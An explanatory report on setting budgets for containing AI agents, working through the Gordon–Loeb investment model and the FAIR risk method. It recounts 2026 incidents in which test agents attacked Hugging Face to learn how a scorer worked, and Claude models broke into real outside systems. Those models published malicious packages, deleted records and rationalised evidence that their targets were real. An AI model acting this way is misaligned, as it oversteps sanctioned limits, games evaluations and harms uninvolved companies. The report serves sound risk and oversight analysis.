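# Deciding how much to spend on containing AI agents: security investment models and catastrophic losses

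## What containing AI agents costs and what a failure can cost

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending requests. It needs access to files, accounts and other computers to be useful, and the same access lets it do damage. Containment means the measures that restrict what an agent can reach and do, and that stop it or limit the damage when it exceeds those restrictions. Organisations that build or run agents have to decide how much to spend on these measures. Economists and security analysts developed methods for setting such budgets in ordinary computer security years before most firms had agents.

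A containment failure occurs when an agent acts outside the bounds set for it. An attacker can cause one by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads, but one can also result from a mistake, such as a wrong network setting, or from the agent choosing a forbidden route to its goal. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a paper from a workshop of thirty experts, that an organisation without explicit limits on what an agent may do cannot tell when the agent has deviated or who is at fault. Their idea of a breach is broader than containment failure because it also includes discriminatory results and flattery of the user.

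### What containment does

Containing an AI agent means preventing harmful actions, detecting them, and limiting or reversing their damage. Prevention relies on sandboxes, which are computing environments with few or no links to the outside, and on permissions that give an agent only the files and accounts its task requires. Detection relies on monitors, often AI models themselves, that read an agent's actions and reasoning and alert staff. To limit damage, organisations keep backups, build switches that halt a run, cancel stolen passwords, and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others.

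These jobs can only partly replace one another. A backup can restore a deleted database, but nothing can undo the exposure of customer records that an agent has copied to a public site. A single tool can also do several of the jobs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

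Alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, is not part of containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists it as a separate safeguard from monitoring and security measures. Better alignment makes an agent less likely to try to cross a bound, while containment is for cases where the agent tries anyway or crosses one by accident.

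### What containment costs

Staff time is the most visible expense. In spring 2026, before the incidents of that summer came to light, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. At an assumed $400,000 a year per engineer, three months of their time would cost $15 million. Only part of that would count as containment spending, because the work also covered ordinary defences against outside attackers.

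Isolated computing costs money too. Engineers have to build the sandboxes, move existing work into them and keep testing that they are secure. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" from this work but gave no dollar figure.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the share varies a good deal between workloads. A laboratory that spent $10 million running monitored agents would spend about $2 million more on monitoring them. This cost grows with use, whereas a company can often pay for a well-designed sandbox once and then maintain it. OpenAI does not intend to pass the monitoring cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

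The losses from delay are harder to estimate. Both laboratories paused some training for weeks after the incidents, and lost whatever they would have earned or learned from the delayed models in that time.

The remaining cost, which appears on no invoice, is the useful work an agent is not allowed to do. An agent without internet access cannot look up current documentation, and one that can only read a customer's record cannot correct it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models this trade-off for a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment brings more productive work, but it raises both the probability of a breach and the damage a breach does. If the firm doubles deployment from one unit to two and holds security spending at one unit, the breach probability rises from one half to two thirds and the damage doubles, so probability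 times damage rises to about 2.7 times its old value.

A firm can protect itself by spending more or by deploying less. Choi finds that where potential losses are high, a more capable system can lead a firm to deploy less of it, even after the firm has adjusted its security budget. The result is theoretical and holds only where more capable systems have broader access that the firm's controls have not narrowed. It does show why a containment budget must count lost work as well as purchases, since a rule that costs nothing to write may prevent a great deal of work.

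### Who sets the budget

Two kinds of organisation face this decision from different positions. The first, a firm that deploys agents, usually buys the model from someone else and controls mainly what it connects the model to. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. A deploying firm has a rough guide to what a failure might cost, because its losses resemble those of other data breaches. Choi also cites IBM's 2024 figure of $4.88 million for the average breach. That figure covers breaches in general, though, and an agent with authority to make payments or change records could do other kinds of harm.

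A laboratory that trains and tests frontier models, the most capable in existence, has less evidence for estimating its losses. It runs models that nobody has used before, sometimes as tens of thousands of agents at a time. To measure what a model can do, it may switch off safeguards that customers would get. Few organisations have done this, and none for long, so there is no table of past losses to consult.

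The two overlap somewhat. Laboratories also use agents for their own office work and coding, and they hand some testing to outside partners. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a single agent may combine a model, tools, stored data and services that different parties maintain, which makes it hard to say who controlled a given decision. It is equally hard to say who should have paid to prevent that decision.

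### Three sizes of loss

Losses from containment failure fall roughly into three sizes. Routine losses, such as a deleted database or a day without a service, are ones an organisation can absorb and repair. Large losses include harm to outside companies, followed by investigations and damaged trust. Catastrophic losses involve mass harm or a situation from which recovery is impossible.

Some routine failures are trivial. OpenAI has described a model in internal use that noticed a missing resource and began exploring other machines without good reason, which the company judged to be of low severity. Early in July 2026, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal software service at OpenAI, and engineers had to rebuild it. That was an ordinary operational loss, but the same agents soon caused a much larger one.

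OpenAI had reduced several models' safeguards to test how well they could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents came to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, judged that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

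Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI received its own alert on July 19 and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it had not run them on this test. When it later ran its current monitoring on the records, the system would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring for this behaviour, which made the trial easier than live detection. Still, the delay seems to have come more from limited monitoring coverage than from missing technology, and more spending can extend that coverage.

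The incidents at Anthropic had a simpler cause, a misconfiguration that left an internet connection open. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases, which it analysed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, a Claude model was attempting a break-in exercise that an outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

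One model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Another attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. TechSpot reported that the database held several hundred rows of production data. A third model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it recognised they were real. In the fourth case, in January, an early version of another model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

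Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened had the test environments been isolated as intended. If so, checking one setting before each test would have prevented them at very little cost. The company also found that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. The check would not have changed the models' tendency to behave this way.

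### What the incidents cost

Published figures cover the investigations far better than the damage. Forlini (2026) reported in a Fortune article, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, that OpenAI had used 3 million GPU hours on its inquiry (GPUs are the processors that run AI models). Three outside infrastructure experts valued those hours at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and Forlini thought $7 million a safe guess. OpenAI may have drawn the hours from its existing research budget and spent nothing extra. An economist would still count them as a cost, because processors used for the inquiry were unavailable for research. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits, provided free by OpenAI, on its separate investigation.

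Hugging Face's losses from the attack are largely unknown. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists, but does not give the cost of that work. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that the company's chief executive asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. That figure was a demand and should not be counted as a measured cost.

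The clean-up of Anthropic's incidents is easier to measure in labour than in money. The company first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and missed one of the four cases. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. No dollar estimate of the harm to the outside companies has turned up, and lawsuits or insurance claims could change the totals for both laboratories.

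None of these events was catastrophic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, though it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. Someone setting a budget can conclude that the probability of a catastrophe is low but above zero, though neither statement gives a figure for that probability to multiply by the size of the loss.

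### Expected loss

The standard approach is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size. In an invented example, a firm's agents have a 10% chance each year of a containment failure, which would cost $20 million on average. The expected loss is 0.10 × $20 million, or $2 million a year. This is a long-run average, since the firm loses nothing in most years and around $20 million in about one year in ten. The firm can use the expected loss to judge spending, because a safeguard pays for itself on average if it reduces that loss by more than the safeguard costs.

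Now suppose the firm faces a different danger, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $20 billion. The expected loss is again $2 million. Many firms could survive losing $20 million, but losing $20 billion would bankrupt nearly all of them and leave other people to bear much of the harm. The firm would also find the smaller probability far harder to check against experience. Can a formula based on expected loss set the budget for containing AI agents when it gives these two dangers the same weight?

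## The Gordon–Loeb model of optimal security spending

The standard model for setting a security budget comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). Gordon and Loeb, accounting scholars at the University of Maryland, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. They treated this as an ordinary investment problem, in which the firm should keep spending as long as one more dollar prevents more than a dollar of loss on average. By January 2026 the model had been cited more than 2,100 times, according to the University of Maryland Smith School of Business (2026).

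The best-known result of the Gordon–Loeb model is that a firm should spend no more on security than about 37% of its expected loss. That figure depends on several conditions, and Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from the start.

### Threat, vulnerability and loss

The model covers one threat over one period, such as a year. The threat probability, t, is the chance that someone attempts a breach. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attempt succeeds against the firm's existing protection. If a breach succeeds, the firm loses an amount of money, λ. The expected loss is t × v × λ.

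For AI agents, an "attempt" is any occasion when an agent tries to go beyond its bounds, for whatever reason. In the invented example, suppose each year has a 50% chance of one attempt, and existing containment fails one time in five. The yearly chance of a containment failure is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

Gordon and Loeb assume that spending can lower v but cannot change t, so they include the threat in the loss and write L = tλ. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, includes it in v instead, so that v is the overall probability of a breach and L is the loss if one happens. The arithmetic is the same either way. The running example follows the later convention, with v = 0.10 and L = $20 million.

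Holding the threat fixed makes sense for a firm whose attackers are outsiders. It fits less well for a laboratory that trains its own agents, since the laboratory can also reduce t by spending money on alignment. The 2002 model does not include that spending.

The firm chooses one thing, its spending z. The breach probability function, S(z,v), is the probability of a breach that remains after spending z when it was v before. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it:

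- A1: S(z,0) = 0. Something that nobody could breach before the spending stays that way.
- A2: S(0,v) = v. A firm that spends nothing keeps the probability it had.
- A3: S falls as z rises, but each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. With enough money the firm can bring it as close to zero as it likes, though never to zero itself. The curve is also smooth, meaning that its slope and the rate at which its slope changes have no sudden jumps.

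A3 implies that even the first few dollars provide some protection, with no set-up costs to pay first. Gordon and Loeb defend this by treating z as spending on top of what the firm already does. For example, a firm with a security team can pay for a few more hours of its time. The 37% figure therefore limits only this additional spending, as a share of the loss the firm expects with its present defences, and not the total security budget.

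### The last dollar saves a dollar

Spending z lowers the expected loss from vL to S(z,v)L. The net benefit is the reduction minus its cost:

(v − S(z,v))L − z

Choosing z to make this as large as possible is the same as making the total cost, S(z,v)L + z, as small as possible. Because of A3, early dollars prevent a lot of loss and later ones prevent less. The firm should stop at the point where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. In symbols, with S_z for the slope of S as spending rises, the optimum z* satisfies

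−S_z(z*,v) × L = 1

If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the firm should spend nothing.

In the running example, spending z million dollars cuts the yearly chance of a containment failure to 0.10/(1+2z). All the figures are illustrative.

| Spending ($ million) | Remaining probability | Expected loss ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
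| 0.25 | 6.7% | 1.33 | 1.58 |
| 0.50 | 5% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.74 | 4.0% | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| 1.00 | 3.3% | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 2.00 | 2% | 0.40 | 2.40 |

The best budget is $0.5 million, which halves the probability to 5% and lowers the total cost from $2 million to $1.5 million. The last $100,000 of that budget prevents about $111,000 of expected loss, while the next $100,000 would prevent only about $91,000. With a budget above $1.5 million, the firm would be worse off, on average, than if it spent nothing.

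The 37% ceiling for this firm is $0.74 million, well above the best budget. People who remember only the percentage can easily mistake the ceiling for a recommendation. If the firm did spend that much, it would lose only about $45,000 a year on average compared with the best budget, because the total cost changes slowly near its lowest point.

A firm can apply the rule without calculus. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou give the example of an imaginary household appliance maker that decides its spending in steps of $1 million. One of its databases would cost $100 million to lose and has a 20% chance of a breach, and spending $z million divides that chance by 1+z. The first million saves $10 million of expected loss, the second $3.3 million and the third $1.7 million. The fourth saves exactly $1 million, so the company stops at $4 million. Another database of the same value has an 80% chance of a breach,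 but the company spends only $3 million on it. This is because the example assumes that spending reduces risk faster where defences are weakest. For this database, spending $z million divides the chance of a breach by (1+z)³, so $3 million removes nearly all of the risk.

### Two families of curves

The optimal spending depends on S. Gordon and Loeb had no measurements of it, so they chose two families of functions that satisfy their assumptions and make the model easy to solve.

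One is the power family, S = v/(αz+1)^β, where α is positive and β is at least 1. Larger values of either number mean more productive spending. The optimum is

z* = ((αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1)/α

The running example belongs to this family, with α = 2 and β = 1, and the formula gives an optimum of (√4 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The more vulnerable a system is, the more the firm should spend on it. For β = 1 the budget never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, and it reaches 25% only when αvL = 4, as it does in the example. If the example's average loss were $5 million or less, the firm should spend nothing extra.

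The other is the exponential family, S = v^(αz+1). Each extra dollar multiplies the remaining probability by a constant factor that depends on v. With α = 1 and z in millions, the first million cuts a 10% vulnerability to 1%, but a 90% vulnerability only to 81%. Very exposed systems are therefore so expensive to protect that the optimal spending on them is zero. In Gordon and Loeb's numerical case, with L = $400,000 and α = 0.00001 per dollar, the firm should spend nothing when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. They give the example of a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people know about the plan that no affordable monitoring would keep it secret.

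The two families thus disagree about an agent with wide access and poor controls. Under the power family it should be first in line for money, and under the exponential family it may deserve none. (A firm can also take some of the agent's access away, but that option lies outside the model.)

In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2010), Willemson points out that when v = 1 the exponential family's function stays at 1 however much the firm spends, which hardly describes any real threat. He also found that the model's three assumptions permit functions under which a system that starts out more vulnerable ends up safer than a less vulnerable one after the same spending, and he proposed a fourth assumption to exclude them. He discusses a Japanese study of e-mail viruses that favoured the exponential family but compared it only with the power family, so another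 curve might have fitted better. Willemson concluded that nobody yet had good grounds for preferring any particular function.

### Proving the 1/e rule

For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the optimal budget never exceeds vL/e, or about 36.8% of vL. They left open whether this limit holds for every function satisfying A1 to A3. Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, later showed that it holds for a much larger class of functions. Lelarge's theorem requires only that S never rises with spending and is log-convex in z.

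A function is log-convex when its logarithm is convex. If a probability falls with spending in this way, each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining probability than the dollar before. A3 is weaker, because it requires only that each dollar remove fewer percentage points than the dollar before. Suppose three equal payments lower a probability from 10% to 6%, then to 3%, then to 1%. The reductions are 4, 3 and 2 percentage points, so they satisfy A3. But the share removed grows from 40% to 50% to 67%, so the curve is not log-convex.

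The proof starts by writing S as v × exp(−g(z)), where g measures how far spending has reduced the probability. g is 0 with no spending, about 0.69 when the probability has halved, and 1 when it has fallen to 1/e of its starting value. If S is log-convex, g is concave, meaning that it rises at a constant or decreasing rate.

1. Since g is concave and starts at zero, its average slope up to z* is at least as steep as its slope at z*, which is g′. So g/z* ≥ g′, and therefore z* ≤ g/g′.
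2. The slope of S is −g′S. The condition that the last dollar saves a dollar becomes g′SL = 1, so 1/g′ = SL. Hence z* ≤ g × S × L.
3. Replacing S by v × exp(−g) gives z* ≤ vL × g × exp(−g).
4. The quantity g × exp(−g) is largest at g = 1, where it equals 1/e. So z* ≤ vL/e.

If the best budget is zero, the limit holds trivially. In the running example, g is 0.69 and g′ is 1 at the optimum, so the inequalities become 0.50 ≤ 0.69 ≤ 0.74.

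A firm reaches the ceiling only when every dollar removes the same share of the remaining probability and the optimum falls at g = 1. It then spends 37% of its original expected loss and still expects to lose another 37%, because reducing the risk further would cost more than it saves.

Why would anyone expect S to be log-convex? Lelarge's answer is that independent protections multiply. Suppose a sandbox stops half of all failures and a monitor catches a third of those that get past it. Together they leave 1/2 × 2/3, or one third, of the original probability. A sensible firm buys whatever removes the largest share per dollar first and moves on to less effective measures later, so the shares shrink as spending grows. (Lelarge's derivation also lets the firm buy a fraction of a protection, which smooths out the steps.)

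The ceiling still holds when no amount of spending can remove part of the danger, as Gordon and Loeb note for the power family, but the best budget can be much smaller. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points in the running example come from failures that no available measure can prevent, and spending works as before on the other 6. The best budget falls from $0.5 million to about $0.27 million because the same spending now prevents less, and the remaining probability is nearly 8%. Spending less is a sensible investment decision here, but the size of the recommended budget is not a measure of how much danger the firm is in.

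### Where the rule fails

Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, answered the question Gordon and Loeb had left open by showing that the limit does not apply to every function that meets their assumptions.

Willemson began by allowing spending to remove a threat completely, which A3 rules out. His function is S = v(1 − z/b)^k for spending below b, and zero once spending reaches b, the price of perfect security. When k is above 2, the curve is smooth enough to satisfy the rest of A3. The optimal budget can then be as high as ((k−1)/k)^(k−1) of the expected loss, which is 44% when k = 3 and approaches 50% as k falls towards 2.

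To make the example satisfy the original assumptions again, he replaced the end of the curve with a tail that approaches zero without reaching it. The firm's best budget lies before the replaced section, so it stays the same. The finished counterexample satisfies A1, A2 and A3 but is not log-convex, because each dollar removes a growing share of the remaining probability.

Willemson then dropped the requirement that the second derivative of S, the rate at which its slope changes, be continuous. That let him use any k above 1, and as k falls towards 1, the highest possible budget rises towards 100% of the expected loss. At k = 1.1 it is already 79%. He did not need to drop the requirement, because for k between 1 and 2 the second derivative is discontinuous only at the point b, and his own method of replacing the tail removes that point. So the original assumptions on their own guarantee only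 that the firm should spend less than its whole expected loss, which Gordon and Loeb had already shown.

The 37% rule can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose that the 10% chance in the running example comes from four separate mistakes, such as settings that staff might get wrong. Each has a 2.5% chance of causing the year's failure, and preventing each one costs $0.45 million. Every fix saves 2.5% of $20 million, or $0.5 million, so the firm should buy all four. It spends $1.8 million, which is 90% of its expected loss. Successive fixes remove a quarter, a third, a half and then all of the remaining probability. The effects of protections multiply when they all stand in the way of the same failure, but they add up when each blocks a different failure, and the 37% rule then no longer holds.

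The shape of the curve matters even when two firms know the same facts about their first purchases. The following comparison is also invented. In every row, the starting probability is 10%, the loss is $20 million, and the first $0.5 million halves the probability. The rows differ only in the effect of spending beyond that. The last row uses Willemson's function with k at its limiting value of 2 and b at about $1.71 million.

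| Curve | Share of remaining probability removed by the next $0.5 million | Best budget ($ million) | Probability left at that budget | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power family (running example) | 33% | 0.50 | 5.0% | 1.50 |
| Exponential family | 50% | 0.74 | 3.6% | 1.46 |
| Willemson's function | 66% | 0.98 | 1.8% | 1.34 |

The best budget nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row. A firm that has measured the effect of only its first half-million dollars cannot tell which row applies to it.

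Willemson credits the economist Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, which depart further from the original model. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) summarises them. Hausken tried curves where extra spending becomes more productive for a while or stays equally productive throughout. On some of these, the best budget jumps from zero to a large sum once vulnerability passes a threshold, and it can exceed 37% of the expected loss. Fixed costs also raise the share of the expected loss worth spending. Gordon and Loeb calculate that a set-up cost of F adds F/vL to it. If the firm in the running example had to pay $0.3 million before any protection worked, it would spend a total of $0.8 million, or 40% of its expected loss, and still come out ahead.

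Krutilla and colleagues describe log-convexity as a necessary condition for the rule, but Lelarge proved that it is sufficient, and a particular firm can stay below 37% without it. For example, if perfect security cost $3.5 million in the bottom row of the table, the best budget would be only 22% of the expected loss. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou accept in their 2016 paper that the rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do. It is therefore safest to say that a firm should not spend more than 37% of its expected loss if its spending has no set-up costs and each extra dollar removes a steady or shrinking share of the remaining danger. Whether containment spending meets these conditions depends on how containment works and can't be settled by algebra.

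### Why Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophes

So far the loss has been a single figure, $20 million, but real failures vary in size. A model with one number for the loss still works, even when some losses are far larger than others, provided the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome and not about the spread. Gordon and Loeb give the example of two investments. One gains $200,000 or loses $100,000 with equal probability. The other gains $40,000 or $60,000, also with equal probability. Both average $50,000, so a risk-neutral firm is indifferent between them.

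For such a firm, the total cost is S times the average loss, plus z. The formula depends on the losses only through their average, as long as spending changes how often failures happen and not how large they are. Suppose nine failures in ten cost $5 million and the tenth costs $155 million. The average is still $20 million, and the best budget is still $0.5 million. The formula also works for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large losses are common enough to dominate the total, if the average is finite and the firm knows it.

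Requiring the firm to know the average loss is demanding, because an error in the average can change the budget substantially. If the true average in the running example were $80 million, the firm should spend $1.5 million instead of $0.5 million.

The formula also recommends spending the same amount, $0.5 million, on each of the two dangers from the end of the previous section, the $20 million loss and the far rarer $20 billion loss, if spending lowers both probabilities in the same proportion. The model recommends no further spending against the $20 billion loss, even though the first $0.5 million only reduces the chance of ruin from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

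Gordon and Loeb did not endorse that conclusion. They assume that the loss is finite and below "some very large number, say M", and they write that the model is not meant for national or public assets or for other cases where "a loss could be catastrophic". They explain in a footnote that risk neutrality becomes unrealistic above M, because people would rather pay the average cost for certain than risk the loss. In another footnote, they add that a risk-averse firm would spend more, by an amount that depends on its risk aversion, but they leave that case aside.

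Gordon and Loeb never say how large M is, and there probably is no general answer, since a loss that would ruin a small software company might mean only a bad quarter for a large one. For most firms, though, $20 billion is clearly above M, so the 37% ceiling doesn't apply to a loss of that size. Nothing in the 2002 paper shows that a firm would be wrong to spend more than 37% of the expected loss to avoid ruin.

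Later extensions do not necessarily lift the restriction. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, but both sides remain risk-neutral. Krutilla and colleagues model protection that lasts for several years and wears out. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models attacks that arrive in bursts. These last two extensions address the timing of spending and attacks, not how a firm should regard its own ruin.

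"Cybersecurity Budgeting: A Cyber Risk Perspective" (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2026) restates the model for a period in which AI has made attacks more frequent and more damaging. The University of Maryland Smith School of Business' summary of the paper, *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), lists eight difficulties in setting a budget. These include estimating potential losses ("especially catastrophic ones"), estimating the probability of a breach, measuring what security spending achieves, and accounting for harm that spreads to customers and suppliers. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou recommend updating the estimates as conditions change, and they keep the benchmark that the best budget should generally not exceed 37% of the expected loss.

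That summary treats catastrophe as a problem of measurement, but in 2002 it was mainly a problem of attitude to risk, which better measurement does not solve. If the firm facing the $20 billion loss learned for certain that the probability was 1 in 10,000, it would have overcome the difficulty on the 2026 list, but the objection in the 2002 footnote would still apply in full. Applying the 37% benchmark to such a loss would need a separate argument for risk neutrality, which the summary does not give.

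The model is more reliable for losses that a firm can absorb, where the main difficulty is estimating its inputs. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is "no simple procedure" for estimating the probabilities of threat and vulnerability. Fourteen years later, they and Zhou named the breach probability and the value of what the firm is protecting as the two weakest inputs, but they still thought a systematic estimate was better than an improvised one.

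## Estimating loss exposure with FAIR

The Gordon–Loeb model needs a breach probability and an average loss, but Gordon and Loeb admitted that they had no simple way to find the probability. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating both quantities. Jack Jones created it. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes it as a standard, and the separate FAIR Institute promotes it. *Modelling cyber risk*, a Risk.net article from before the European Union's data protection rules took effect in 2018, describes FAIR as already the most common approach among banks.

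### What a yearly average hides

The simplest way to express a security risk in money is the annualised loss expectancy, which is the yearly frequency of losses multiplied by their average size. In the running example it is $2 million, the same as the expected loss.

A firm with 200 small failures a year, at $10,000 each, has the same annualised loss expectancy as the firm in the running example. It can treat the $2 million as a running cost because next year will probably resemble this one, which isn't true for a firm whose losses are rare and large. The single figure also doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. A frequency of 0.1 could come from decades of records or from a guess in a meeting.

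FAIR still multiplies the frequency of losses by their size, but it uses ranges instead of single numbers and splits each factor into parts that are meant to be easier to estimate.

### How FAIR breaks a loss into parts

The 2021 version of The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines risk as the probable frequency and size of future loss. An analyst begins with one scenario, in which a "threat agent" acts against something the firm owns. The threat agent can be a criminal, a careless employee, a storm or, in a containment failure, the AI agent itself.

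Frequency has two parts, which correspond to the threat and vulnerability in Gordon and Loeb's 2002 paper. Threat event frequency is the number of attempts per year, and susceptibility (which the standard also calls vulnerability) is the probability that an attempt leads to a loss. Their product is the loss event frequency, which is 0.1 losses a year in the running example.

If analysts cannot estimate the number of attempts and susceptibility directly, they can estimate the factors that determine them. The number of attempts depends on how often the threat agent comes into contact with the asset and how likely it is to act when it does. Susceptibility is the probability that the threat agent's capability exceeds the strength of the defences. Analysts express capability and strength as percentiles of the population of attackers, so a password that defeats 80% of attackers has a strength at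 the 80th percentile.

This lower level suits AI agents poorly. In the standard, the decision to act depends on the value of the target, the effort required and the risk of getting caught, but an agent that exceeds its bounds to finish a task may not weigh those things as a burglar would. Percentiles also require a population for comparison, and a laboratory testing a model more capable than any before it has nothing to rank the model against. The Open Group advises analysts to stay at the highest level for which they have good data. For a laboratory, that probably means counting recorded attempts to cross a bound and calculating the share that succeeded.

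A loss has two parts. Primary loss is the direct cost to the firm, such as lost output, staff time and replacement equipment. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, as when customers leave, regulators impose fines or victims sue. Only some incidents cause secondary loss, so the analyst estimates both its probability and its size.

Suppose every failure in the running example costs $8 million directly, and 40% of failures also lead to lawsuits and lost customers costing another $30 million. The average loss per failure is 8 + 0.4 × 30, or $20 million, but no failure costs exactly that, since 60% cost $8 million and 40% cost $38 million. The $30 million includes only the firm's own losses. If a customer is harmed but never reacts against the firm, FAIR counts no secondary loss.

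### From expert ranges to a loss exceedance curve

Analysts following The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, also from 2021, estimate a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for each factor. They should be 90% confident that the true value lies between the minimum and maximum, with a 5% chance that it falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above. To test a range, an analyst imagines choosing between two bets with the same $1,000 prize. One pays if the true value lies within the range, and the other pays if the analyst spins a wheel that has a 90% chance of winning. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

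Software then converts each range into a probability distribution and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates thousands of imaginary years. For each year, it randomly draws the number of failures and the cost of each, then adds up the costs. If 490 out of 10,000 simulated years have losses above $20 million, the estimated chance of such a year is 4.9%. A loss exceedance curve plots the chance of exceeding each possible loss amount in a year.

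FAIR software usually uses the PERT distribution, a smooth curve that starts at the minimum, peaks at the most likely value and ends at the maximum. The documentation for pyfair, a Python program for FAIR, calls it the most common distribution in FAIR. *Know your cyber blind spots* (2021), a critique by the actuarial firm Milliman, reports that the industry's cyber models rely on it. The Open Group does not require any particular distribution.

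To value a control, analysts run the model with and without it and compare the results. The Open Group classifies controls by which part of the scenario they change. Cutting an agent's internet connection reduces contact, and narrow permissions reduce susceptibility. Backups and emergency switches reduce the loss. Monitoring can also reduce the loss, and it may deter attempts, but only if the threat agent knows about it. FAIR therefore covers more kinds of spending than the Gordon–Loeb model, in which money can only lower the chance that an attempt succeeds.

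In this invented comparison, a firm has a 10% chance of one failure a year. The loss from a failure follows a PERT distribution with a minimum of $5 million, a most likely value of $8 million and a maximum of $100 million. A sandbox would halve the chance of failure, while an emergency switch would halve the cost of every failure.

| Case | Average yearly loss ($ million) | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing over $20 million | Chance of losing over $50 million |
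|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new control | 2.3 | 10% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Sandbox | 1.1 | 5% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Emergency switch | 1.1 | 10% | 1.3% | 0% |

Each control prevents about $1.1 million of loss a year on average, so they are equally good by annualised loss expectancy. But the curves differ, and a firm that could not survive a $50 million loss should prefer the switch.

However, a few points from the curve can be misleading. The FAIR Institute's *Drawing FAIR™ Conclusions from Cyentia's Information Risk Insights Study (IRIS)* describes reports that give the 10th and 90th percentiles, the most likely loss, and the minimum and maximum. In the running example, nine years in ten have no failure, so both percentiles and the most likely loss are zero.

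Some software also distorts the curve for rare events. pyfair multiplies the yearly frequency by the size of the loss without rounding the frequency to a whole number. One of its examples has a frequency averaging 0.3 a year and a fixed loss of $5 million. The simulated years cluster around $1.5 million, although a real year would cost either nothing or at least $5 million. The average is right, but the curve leaves out the years with losses of $5 million or more.

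The Open Group uses two labels to warn that a low risk estimate is falsely reassuring. A risk is "fragile" if a single control keeps losses rare despite frequent attempts, and "unstable" if losses are rare only because attempts are rare. An agent that often probes its sandbox and has no other barrier is a fragile risk. A well-behaved agent with broad access and no barriers is an unstable risk, and the estimate could become wrong as soon as the firm switches to a new model.

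### FAIR applied to AI agents

The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* adapts the method for firms that deploy agents. The analyst first lists the valuable systems and data that the agent can reach. The analyst then applies Meta's rule of thumb that an agent working without human approval or another reliable check should do no more than two of the following in one session: read untrusted material, access sensitive data, and change something or communicate with outsiders. To estimate the risk in money, the analyst needs the number of actions the agent takes, the share that go wrong and the cost of each failure. Finally, the analyst adds the price of each control and how much it would reduce the risk.

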